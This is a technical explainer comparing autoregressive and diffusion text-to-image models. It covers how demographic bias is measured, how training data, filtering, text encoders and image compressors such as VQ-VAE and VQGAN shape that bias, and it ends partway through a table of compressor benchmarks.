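# Autoregressive and diffusion models for text-to-image generation, and how each takes up bias from its training data

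## The two kinds of image generator and how bias is measured

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL-E series, Google's Imagen, Midjourney, and Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. Developers train these models on very large collections of images with accompanying text, mostly gathered from the web, and the models learn the patterns in those collections. If most pictures captioned "surgeon" show men, a model that fits its training data well will mostly generate male surgeons.

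The model learns a distribution p(x|c), the probability of each possible image x given a text c. It generates a picture by taking one random sample from that distribution, so the same prompt entered twice gives two different pictures. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about bias from a single picture of a male surgeon. Instead, they generate a batch of images from one prompt and count how many show men.

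### Two ways of generating an image

An autoregressive model generates an image as a sequence of tokens. A tokeniser, made up of a separate encoder and decoder, first turns each training image into a grid of tokens, usually entries in a fixed codebook. The main network then learns to predict each token from the text and the tokens before it. To generate a new image, it predicts one token at a time, adding each to the sequence, and the tokeniser's decoder converts the completed sequence into pixels. The original DALL-E of January 2021 worked this way, as do many unified multimodal models, which both interpret and generate images. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which one language model handles both text and image tokens.

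A diffusion model works on the whole image at once. In training, software adds random noise to real images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of many steps, guided by the prompt at every step, until a clean image remains. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that training typically divides the noising into 1,000 steps, though a fast solver needs only about 20 to generate a picture. Stable Diffusion works on latents, a compressed representation of the image, and decodes them to pixels at the end. Hybrid models combine autoregressive prediction with a diffusion component.

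### The pipeline, and how much of it is architecture

The generator is one stage in a longer chain, and a stereotype can enter or change strength at any point along it.

| Stage | What happens there | Autoregressive model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers collect images with text | No inherent difference | No inherent difference |
| Text encoder | The prompt becomes numbers that steer the generator | Often the language model itself | Usually a separate pretrained network |
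| Compression | Images become a shorter representation | Image tokens | Latents |
| Generator | The network learns p(x\|c) | Predicts the next token | Removes noise |
| Sampling settings | The operator chooses how to draw from the trained model | For example, how strongly to favour likely tokens | For example, the number of steps and any fresh noise |
| Later tuning | Developers train further on selected images or preferences | Possible | Possible |
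| Prompt rewriting | A product edits the user's text before generation | Possible | Possible |

Strictly, "architecture" covers compression, the generator, and the way the text encoder connects to it. Training images and prompt rewriters fall outside it, because a company could use the same ones with either kind of generator. Sampling settings are harder to classify, because the architecture determines which settings exist but people choose the values. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) treats the sampler as separate from the trained network because changing its settings can raise or lower bias without retraining. *Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) notes that safety filters and refusals make fairness partly a property of the served system. Comparing two finished products therefore means comparing all seven stages at once.

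### Four things called bias

Most audits use a neutral prompt, one that names a role or trait but no gender, race or age, such as "a photo of a nurse". Suppose that men hold 70% of the positions in some job, that 80% of the training images of the job show men, and that a model given a neutral prompt for it produces men 95% of the time. How biased is the model? The output is 45 percentage points away from an even split, 25 points away from the workforce, and 15 points away from the training data. Other outputs would get quite different verdicts:

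| Share of men in the output | Against an even split (50%) | Against the workforce (70%) | Against the training images (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +45 points | +25 points | +15 points: amplified |
| 80% | +30 points | +10 points | 0: copied |
| 70% | +20 points | 0 | −10 points: weakened |
| 50% | 0 | −20 points | −30 points: weakened |

Liu and colleagues use the even split, which is the easiest baseline to apply because it requires no outside data. It also assumes that a generator ought to show each group equally often. Shen and colleagues argue that equality is not always the ideal, and their method lets a developer set another target, such as 75% young people and 25% old.

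Other tests compare the pictures with real-world statistics to see whether they misrepresent the world as it is. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) compared the output of DALL-E 2 with US labour statistics, and Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, did the same for four generations of Stable Diffusion. The choice of country matters because a prompt for "a cleaner" doesn't specify a country. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, use both US and EU figures. They keep this score separate from the even-split score, calling the real-world statistics the "as-is" world and the even split the "should-be" world. A model can match both only if the workforce is itself evenly split.

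Neither baseline shows whether a model amplified the bias in its training data. Roos and colleagues therefore object to work that treats a gap between a model's output and real-world statistics as amplification, since the model may only have copied a skew that was already in the images. Researchers use the term loosely. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews 36 papers and describes one that estimates amplification against real-world statistics and another that estimates it against training images. Only the second comparison measures bias amplification. Roos and colleagues make this comparison using ρ, the share of images that match the stereotype (male surgeons, female nurses). Amplification means that ρ is higher in the output than in the dataset. A claim that one architecture is more exposed to dataset bias is a claim about this comparison,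 and the other baselines provide only indirect evidence for it.

This comparison is also the hardest to make, because it requires access to the training images, which commercial developers rarely give, and because the result can depend on the wording of the prompt. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that women made up 29.8% of the accountants in the training images for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 34.9%, 5.4%, 42.1% and 45.2% of those generated from four neutral prompts. The 5.4% result suggests that the model strongly amplifies the male skew, while the other three suggest that it reduces it.

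Depiction bias is a separate matter, because it remains when the prompt has already fixed who appears. A user asks for a woman engineer and gets one, so there is nothing left to count, but the woman smiles at the camera where a man would be working at the machine. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, define it with matched pairs. For a job p they generate a woman and a man from the same starting noise s, so that the gender word is the only cause of any difference between the two images, and then take the average difference:

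$$\beta_p = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\phi(x^{\text{woman}}_{p,s}) - \phi(x^{\text{man}}_{p,s})\right]$$

Here φ(x) is a list of visual facts that the prompt did not specify, such as pose, gaze, framing, held objects, expression and clothing. The list excludes hair and facial hair because they signal the gender that the user asked for. If β is zero for every item, the model depicts women and men in that job alike. The researchers also compute this gap for prompts that name no job and subtract it, to separate what the occupation adds from how the model depicts women in general.

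A vision-language model filled in the list by answering questions about each image, with instructions to write "the person" and never to infer gender. The design suits diffusion models because two images can start from the same noise. An autoregressive model has no starting noise, so its pairs would be less closely matched.

### Two scores for the size of a skew

For neutral prompts, two scores recur in the literature, and both measure distance from an even split. Shen and colleagues averaged the gap between the shares of every pair of groups, and Liu and colleagues call the result representation disparity. With K groups whose shares of the images are f₁ to f_K:

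$$\text{RD} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i<j}\left|f_i - f_j\right|$$

Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-EVAL*, instead averaged each group's distance from an equal share, the mean absolute deviation:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\left|f_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

With two groups, whose shares are p and 1 − p, there is only one pair, so representation disparity is |2p − 1|. Both shares are equally far from one half, so mean absolute deviation is |p − ½|, always half the representation disparity. For a batch with 80% men and 20% women, representation disparity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and mean absolute deviation is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. For the 95% male output above, they are 0.9 and 0.45.

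With more than two groups, representation disparity is no longer twice the mean absolute deviation, and the ratio between them depends on how the images are distributed. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a disparity of 0.30 and a deviation of 0.225, a ratio of 1.33, whereas shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.167 and 0.10, a ratio of 1.67. The maximum of each measure also depends on the number of groups, K. When only one group ever appears, representation disparity is 2/K, which is 1 for two groups, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for eight. So when Liu and colleagues report 0.90 for gender and 0.48 for race in the same model, the race figure is closer to its maximum. The maximum mean absolute deviation is 0.5 with two genders and 0.18 with the ten skin tones that Cho and colleagues use. Zhao and colleagues multiply representation disparity by K/2 so that it always runs from 0 to 1. Their version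 equals Liu's for two groups, but their figures for age or skin tone must be divided by K/2 before they can be compared with Liu's.

Neither score shows which gender is overrepresented. A model that generates 80% men and one that generates 80% women both get 0.6, and a model that makes every engineer male and every nurse female gets the maximum of 1 on both prompts. It is better to score each prompt separately and then average the scores, because pooling the images first would let the male engineers and female nurses cancel out.

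The number of images generated per prompt affects the bias score. Cho and colleagues generated nine per prompt, while Liu and colleagues generated 160. By chance alone, a generator with even odds would average a mean absolute deviation of about 0.14 with nine images and about 0.03 with 160. Low scores from small batches therefore contain a lot of noise.

### How software labels the people in the images

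Most audits use software to label images because there can be many thousands of them. Shen and colleagues detect the faces in each picture, keep the largest, and run gender and race classifiers on it. Cho and colleagues label gender by asking BLIP-2, a vision-language model, whether the person looks male or female. To label skin tone, they locate the face, correct for the estimated lighting, and calculate a colour angle from the skin's lightness and yellow-blue balance. They then choose the nearest of the ten tones on the Monk scale, a standard set of swatches.

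Bias measurements record perceived gender and perceived skin tone, because a generated person has no identity against which to check the label. Only 6 of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed looked beyond two genders. Race is even harder to measure. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) states that artificial images have no possible ground truth for race, and its classifier was especially unreliable for images that it labelled Hispanic. Shen and colleagues merged seven racial categories into four because classifiers confused some of them. White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces share one of the merged categories, so a model that generates only white people gets the same score as one that generates a mixture of the three. Cho and colleagues switched to skin tone to avoid racial categories, but shadows and lighting can still distort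 the reading.

A classifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. BLIP-2 was right on 82% of a dataset of real photographs, but it agreed with a human expert on 99.2% of generated images, after the expert had skipped any in which gender was unclear. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 generated faces. FairFace and CLIP reached 95–96% on race and over 99% on gender, while DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown used, reached 88% on race and 93% on gender. The prompts for these faces named the group, as in "a group of three Black women", and faces from neutral prompts may well be more ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues' classifier was 88% accurate overall on a deliberately difficult set of generated images.

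A classifier that mislabels men and women at the same rate makes a skew look smaller. If it mislabels 12% of each, a batch that is 95% male registers as about 84% male, and the measured representation disparity drops from 0.90 to 0.68. Unequal error rates are worse because they can make a balanced batch look skewed. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, in which commercial classifiers misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. Vendors have since narrowed these gaps in accuracy between groups. If a classifier labeled 30% of women as men and made no mistakes about men, an evenly split batch would register as 65% male.

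None of this is enough to explain away the larger findings. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared the racial make-up of faces generated by eight models with that of a reference population. The total variation distance, which is the share of images that would have to change group for the two to match, ranged from 0.23 to 0.81. Classifier error would have to be of similar size to produce such gaps by itself. Small differences between two models are much less reliable, particularly if one model's images are harder to label. In an extreme case, Shen and colleagues retrained a diffusion model's denoising network to reduce gender bias, and the classifier then assigned some of its faces to one gender when they looked to people like the other. Poor image quality can also make labelling impossible. Cho and colleagues left DALL-E Small, an autoregressive model, out of their bias analysis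 because its images were too distorted to interpret.

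## What the training data and the text encoder contribute

A text-to-image model can pick up social associations from two sources before it generates any images. One is the set of captioned images used to train its generator. The other is its text encoder, which has usually been trained on a separate dataset.

### Captioned images from the web

LAION-5B, the best-known public collection, supplied the training images for the early versions of Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann (2022) describes how its builders started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used an existing CLIP model to select pairs in which the text matched the image, leaving more than 5.8 billion pairs. The text is mostly alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. Google's Conceptual Captions and Kakao Brain's COYO-700M are smaller collections that also pair web images with alt text.

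The most detailed audit covers LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million image-text pairs. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and label almost 200 million people in 107.5 million images. The software labelled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. It found no visible cue to race for more than half of the people. It labelled about 28% of all the people as White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. The race labels are uncertain, since the classifier agreed with human annotators only about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.64 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

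Excluding unclear cases, men are about 55% of the people in the dataset, which is much too mild a skew to explain a batch of CEOs who are all men. Associations between groups and particular words matter more. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% above its baseline, the share of Black people was 51% above, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% above, or about triple. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% below baseline. Captions of men were also more often negative than captions of women (33% against 21%, excluding neutral ones).

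Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, try to separate the effects of scarcity and association by comparing the images a model generates for paired prompts such as "rich" and "poor". A model that overproduces White people for both prompts has a general default, which they attribute to a shortage of other groups in the training data. A model that overproduces White people for "rich" and underproduces them for "poor" has learned an association. On a scale from 0 (pure default) to 100 (pure association), eight diffusion models scored between 62 and 66. These scores are weak evidence about causes because the test doesn't examine the training images.

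Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of women in the training images for thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and compared it with the share in 100 images per category from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight-line fit from the data explained 64% and 63% of the variation in the models' gender skew. For CLIP models trained on the same dataset, the figure was mostly between 57% and 71%, depending on the test images. The fit shows that the data predict which categories skew male or female, but not whether the model amplifies the skew, because a model that exaggerated every skew by the same factor would also fit a straight line perfectly. The equivalent test for race was inconclusive because too few images paired each concept with people who were not White.

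### How filtering changed the share of women

In 2022, while preparing the data for DALL-E 2, OpenAI compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, which cut about 5% of the dataset. It then trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data generated more men than women, while the model trained on the filtered data generated almost only men.

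The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would still have made up 48% of the total after filtering. This change seems too small to explain an almost entirely male batch of CEOs, so either the filters removed women very unevenly across kinds of pictures or training magnified the loss. OpenAI published no breakdown that would show which explanation is right.

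To correct the problem, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each remaining image a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and it counts in training as if it appeared four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" both came within 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The correction removed only the bias that filtering had added, so the unfiltered model's tendency to depict CEOs as men remained.

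OpenAI later made the filters less strict. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. Both the problem and the remedy would also apply to an autoregressive model, because the weights multiply the training loss, whatever that loss measures.

### The bias amplification paradox

A model that fits its training data should copy a skew in that data, but many models seem to exaggerate it. Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar investigated this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 random LAION images whose captions named the occupation. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 to generate 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used CLIP to label the gender of each person and kept only images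 with a single face and a confident label.

For each occupation they calculated

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. They left out occupations in which the majority gender differed between the two. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 percentage points, which looks like considerable amplification.

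Their example of engineers shows what is wrong with the comparison. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those generated, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. But the training captions came in two kinds. Where the caption stated the person's gender, 40% of the engineers were women. Where it did not, only 10% were. These figures average to 25% if half the captions state a gender:

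$$25\% = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 40\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10\%$$

People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the female mechanics in the data but only 30% of the male ones. A test prompt that doesn't specify gender resembles the captions that leave it out, so a model that copied its data perfectly would show women in 10% of its images of engineers. Women make up a larger share of all the engineers in the dataset, so comparing the output with that full group makes the model appear to amplify bias when it has only copied its data.

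Short prompts differ from captions in other ways too. Training captions with the word "president" referred to the heads of companies, business associations and a basketball team's operations, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were progressively closer to the prompts:

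| Comparison | Average amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

About a third of the apparent amplification remains after the closest matching of captions to the original prompts. How much remains depends on the prompt's wording, with 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The final figure of 0.68 slightly understates the amplification, because many of the training captions stated a gender and the model followed them. For captions that did not, amplification was 2.05 points. Stable Diffusion therefore probably amplifies gender bias slightly, though subtler differences between captions and prompts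 could account for some of the remaining amplification.

This explanation attributes the skew to a mismatch between how people caption images and how they ask for them, rather than to a fault in the generator. It doesn't help a user who types "an engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. The study covered only Stable Diffusion, but an autoregressive model also learns p(x|c) from captions, so it should be susceptible to the same effect.

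### Machine-written captions and synthetic images

Many newer models learn from captions that a vision-language model wrote. These made up 95% of the training captions for DALL-E 3, according to OpenAI's 2023 paper, and 50% for Stable Diffusion 3, according to Stability AI's 2024 paper. They are longer than alt text and often describe a person's gender, clothes and surroundings, which could widen the gap between captions and short prompts. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type instead.

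Machine-written captions may weaken some associations. Girrbach and colleagues had a captioning model describe the people in LAION-400M, and its captions contained few crime-related words and were positive overall. A generator trained on them would have less opportunity to learn a link between Middle Eastern faces and crime. But the images would be the same, so most of the nurses in them would still be women.

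Some developers also train on synthetic images. DeepSeek's 2025 report on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, describes a training stage with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. If the synthetic images come from a diffusion model, that model's biases become part of the autoregressive model's training data.

Outsiders cannot audit most current training sets as they audited LAION, because companies keep the images private, but a model's output offers an indirect clue to what its training set contains. In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) generated 100 images for each of ten professions with five open models, and nine people labelled them by majority vote. Alibaba's Qwen-Image produced 95–99% East Asian people for every profession except politicians, 98% of whom were White. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, produced 76–95% White people. All five models, however,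 showed almost all nurses as women.

All five are diffusion models, so the type of generator cannot explain why their racial defaults differ so much. Different training images are the obvious possible cause, but the models also differ in their text encoders and later tuning.

### How a text encoder links "nurse" to women

A text encoder turns a prompt into embeddings, which are vectors that represent its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Image generators use three main kinds of encoder:

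- CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned images. Its training pulls the vector for a caption towards the vector for the matching image, so it absorbs associations from pictures as well as words.
- T5, from Google, learned from text alone by filling in missing passages. Its associations come from how people write about nurses, not from photographs of them.
- A full language model also learns mostly from text, but it can follow instructions and fill in details that the user left out.

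Developers can combine them. FLUX.1-dev, for example, uses both CLIP and T5.

The embedding of the prompt "a nurse" can lean towards one gender even though the prompt doesn't specify one. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, found that the embedding of "nurse" in Stable Diffusion's encoder was closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". The input to the generator is therefore already skewed towards a woman.

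*LightFair* (2025) reports a similar result with images. CLIP's vector for "CEO" was closer to pictures of male CEOs, and its vector for "nurse" to pictures of female nurses. The researchers then generated 500 images for each of 80 occupations. The closer an occupation's embedding was to one gender, the more skewed its images tended to be. *FAIRT2V* (2026), which studies video generators, also found that CLIP's embeddings of 16 occupations formed gendered clusters before video generation began.

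A correlation of this kind does not reveal how much of the skew begins in the encoder, since the generator may have learned the same stereotype from its own training images. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, followed the association through the pipeline. They took 418 captions from Conceptual Captions that mentioned a "person" or "people", and made a feminine and a masculine version of each. All three versions started from the same noise. The table gives the average similarity between the neutral version and each gendered one:

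| Model | Text embedding: feminine / masculine | Denoised latent: feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.770 / 0.798 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.767 / 0.790 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.755 / 0.782 |

The neutral prompt was closer to the masculine prompt than to the feminine one every time, and the same was true of the finished images. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which use different text encoders, the gap between the two similarities fell from 0.022 to 0.002 in the text embeddings, but only from 0.028 to 0.023 in the latents. The generator may supply much of the bias itself, or similarities from the two encoders may not be on the same scale.

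A similar problem affects the claim in *LightFair* that the denoising network amplifies the encoder's bias. The paper compares a gap between text embeddings with a gap between image embeddings, and the two gaps may not be on the same scale either.

### Editing and swapping the encoder

Editing the encoder provides more direct evidence. *LightFair* retrained only the text encoder, and the images became less biased. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) adjusts only the CLIP embedding in FLUX.1-dev and leaves T5 unchanged. So changing the embedding can change who appears in the image. That doesn't prove the bias started in the encoder, because changing the encoder could also compensate for a stereotype in the generator.

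Mansi and colleagues argue that both the text encoder and the denoising network carry the stereotype. In their comparison, methods that edit only one of the two reduced the imbalance but also produced many more images that no longer showed the requested occupation. They attribute this to the denoising network having learned to work with one particular set of embeddings, which it can process incorrectly after an edit. They got better results by adjusting both parts together.

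Swapping only the text encoder would be a cleaner test of its effect, but the comparisons so far changed other things too. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan generated images of people with 93 stigmatised identities or conditions using three versions of Stable Diffusion: 1.5, which has CLIP; 2.1, which has OpenCLIP; and XL, which has both. Skin tones from XL were about 14% darker than those from the older versions and about 30% less varied. But XL also has about three times as many parameters as 1.5 and a new image compressor, so the encoder may have had little to do with these differences.

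The evidence on language-model encoders has the same weakness. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,024 prompts, with ten images per prompt. Four used CLIP or T5 as text encoders. The other four, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, used language models, and their output was more skewed on average at every level of prompt detail. All eight generate images by denoising, so autoregressive image generation can't explain the difference. But the two groups also differ in training data, size and tuning, any of which could have caused it.

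Park and colleagues tested whether the bias came from the system prompt, a hidden instruction to the language model on how to interpret the user's text. Unlike prompt rewriting, a system prompt doesn't change the user's words. Removing it weakened the gender associations in the embeddings but barely affected the pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, average bias fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5, though gender bias in SANA rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. System prompts therefore explain little of the bias in these two models, and most of it must come from the language model's own associations, the generator or the training images.

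### Which routes the two kinds of generator share

Training data biases autoregressive and diffusion models in the same ways, through the number of people from each group, the words that accompany them, the images that filters remove, and the mismatch between captions and prompts. One architecture could still pick up more bias than the other from the same data, but none of the studies above tests that.

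In practice, autoregressive and diffusion models differ in their text encoders. Diffusion models have mostly used CLIP or T5, while in many autoregressive models the same language model that learned how people write about nurses also generates images of nurses. Researchers cannot swap such a model's encoder without replacing the generator, so they have to look for bias inside the model, as Liu and colleagues did when they audited the components of VILA-U.

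This pairing is a matter of habit. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 are diffusion models with language-model encoders, and a developer could equally attach T5 to an autoregressive generator. But if language models do add bias, an audit that compares an older diffusion model with a unified autoregressive one could find the autoregressive model more biased because of its language model, even if predicting tokens added no bias.

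## How images are compressed into discrete tokens or continuous latents

Both kinds of generator usually work on a compressed version of the image to reduce computation. A 256 by 256 colour picture contains 196,608 numbers, and most of the information in them is detail too fine for a person to notice. Most autoregressive models use a transformer, a network that compares every element of a sequence with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Diffusion on raw pixels also takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 GPU-days.

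Developers train a compressor first, freeze it, and then train the generator on compressed images. If the compressor gives two different faces the same code, the generator cannot distinguish them, and the decoder produces the same picture for both.

### Vector quantisation step by step

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the standard way of turning an image into discrete tokens. Their model, the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), handles a 128 by 128 image as follows:

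1. An encoder network converts the image into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors.
2. A quantiser compares each vector with the 512 entries of a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors, and replaces it with the nearest entry.
3. A decoder network rebuilds the image from the grid of replacements.

After step 2, the position of an entry in the codebook is enough to identify each vector, so the image becomes 1,024 whole numbers. These are the image tokens. If z_e(x) is the encoder's output at one grid position and e₁ to e_K are the codebook entries, the decoder receives

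$$z_q(x) = e_k, \quad k = \arg\min_j \|z_e(x) - e_j\|$$

Suppose a codebook holds the entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2). The distances from this output to the entries are 0.92, 0.22 and 1.20. The second entry is closest, so the token is 2 and the decoder receives (1, 0). The decoder cannot recover the difference between (0.9, 0.2) and (1, 0), which is called the quantisation error.

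The encoder, codebook and decoder learn together by minimising a loss with three terms:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|\text{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z_e(x) - \text{sg}[e_k]\|^2$$

The first, the reconstruction term, compares the original image x with the rebuilt image x̂. The other two measure the distance between the encoder's output and the chosen entry, but each moves only one of them, because sg ("stop-gradient") treats whatever is inside its brackets as a constant. The codebook term moves the entry towards the encoder's output, while the commitment term moves the output towards the entry so that outputs don't drift away faster than the codebook entries are updated. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 made little difference.

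The lookup creates a problem for training. A small change to the encoder's output usually leaves the same entry nearest, so the rebuilt image doesn't change and the encoder gets no signal about how to improve. The solution is the straight-through gradient, which skips the lookup on the way back and copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, writes the trick as

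$$z_q^{ST} = z_e + \text{sg}[z_q - z_e]$$

In the forward pass, z_e cancels and leaves z_q. In the backward pass, the bracket is treated as a constant, so the derivative with respect to z_e is 1. This approximation is more accurate when z_e and z_q are close together.

Many implementations replace the codebook term with a running average. Each entry then sits at the mean of the encoder outputs assigned to it (*Generative Models*, 2026). In the original DALL-E, the encoder instead scored all 8,192 entries at each position, and during training the decoder received a weighted blend of them (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021). The blend gradually sharpened towards a single entry, and after training the encoder picked the highest-scoring entry.

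### What VQGAN added

VQ-VAE reconstructions are slightly blurry because the decoder is trained to minimise squared error. If the code doesn't specify where each strand of hair lies, the decoder produces the average of the possible images, which blurs the strands together.

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, changed the loss to address this. Their VQGAN replaces the squared error with a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from the two images. It also adds an adversarial loss from a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish patches of real images from patches of rebuilt ones. The total is L_VQ + λL_GAN, with a weight that adjusts itself during training:

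$$\lambda = \frac{\nabla_{G_L}[L_{\text{rec}}]}{\nabla_{G_L}[L_{\text{GAN}}] + \delta}$$

The numerator and denominator are the gradients of the perceptual and adversarial losses at the decoder's last layer, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight therefore keeps the two losses at a similar strength. With these changes, Esser and colleagues could compress a 256 by 256 image into 256 tokens and still get sharp pictures.

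A sharp reconstruction can still be inaccurate, because the adversarial loss rewards detail that looks real, whether or not it matches the original. When the tokens don't specify the texture of a face, the decoder can fill in texture typical of its training images.

### Continuous latents, and the compression arithmetic

The autoencoder in latent diffusion closely resembles VQGAN. Rombach and colleagues kept VQGAN's perceptual and adversarial losses but removed the codebook lookup, so the latents are continuous. A small KL penalty pulls them towards a standard normal distribution, which keeps their values from spreading arbitrarily far.

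DALL-E's compressor turns a 256 by 256 image into a 32 by 32 grid, or 1,024 tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 entries, and since 8,192 is 2¹³, it takes 13 bits to store. The raw image has three colour values of 8 bits per pixel:

$$\frac{256 \times 256 \times 3 \times 8}{1{,}024 \times 13} = \frac{1{,}572{,}864}{13{,}312} \approx 118$$

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side of a 512 by 512 image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers, called channels, at each position:

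$$\frac{512 \times 512 \times 3}{64 \times 64 \times 4} = \frac{786{,}432}{16{,}384} = 48$$

The figures of 118 and 48 are not comparable, because the first counts bits and the second counts values. The table gives both, assuming 16 bits for each of Stable Diffusion's latent values:

| Compressor | Compressed form | Fewer values | Fewer bits | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE, 128 × 128 image | 1,024 tokens, 512 entries | 48 times | 43 times | 0.56 |
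| DALL-E, 256 × 256 image | 1,024 tokens, 8,192 entries | 192 times | 118 times | 0.20 |
| VQGAN, 256 × 256 image | 256 tokens, 1,024 entries | 768 times | 614 times | 0.04 |
| Stable Diffusion, 512 × 512 image | 64 × 64 × 4 numbers | 48 times | 24 times | 1.00 |

At 16 bits per latent value, Stable Diffusion keeps about five times as many bits per pixel as DALL-E and 25 times as many as VQGAN. The real gap is probably smaller, since a latent value may not need all 16 bits.

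Rombach and colleagues attribute the difference in compression to the generators. Every extra token increases the computation an autoregressive transformer needs, which forces heavy compression, while their diffusion network processes a two-dimensional grid with convolutions and handles large grids better. The choice of generator therefore influences how much detail the compressor discards but doesn't determine it.

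### How much detail survives

Faces and lettering suffer first, because small errors in them are obvious. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledged that DALL-E's compressor sometimes lost the writing on a shopfront or the texture of a cat's fur. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, measured such losses by compressing and rebuilding real images, with no generator involved. They used 6,000 images containing text and a second set with 17,700 faces. One program tried to read each rebuilt word, and a face-recognition model compared each rebuilt face with the original, with 1 meaning identical. These are the averages at 256 by 256 pixels:

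| Compressor | Type | Shrinks each side by | Words read correctly | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Discrete | 16 | 1.1% | 0.10 |
| LlamaGen | Discrete | 16 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| UniTok | Discrete | 16 | 44.6% | 0.35 |
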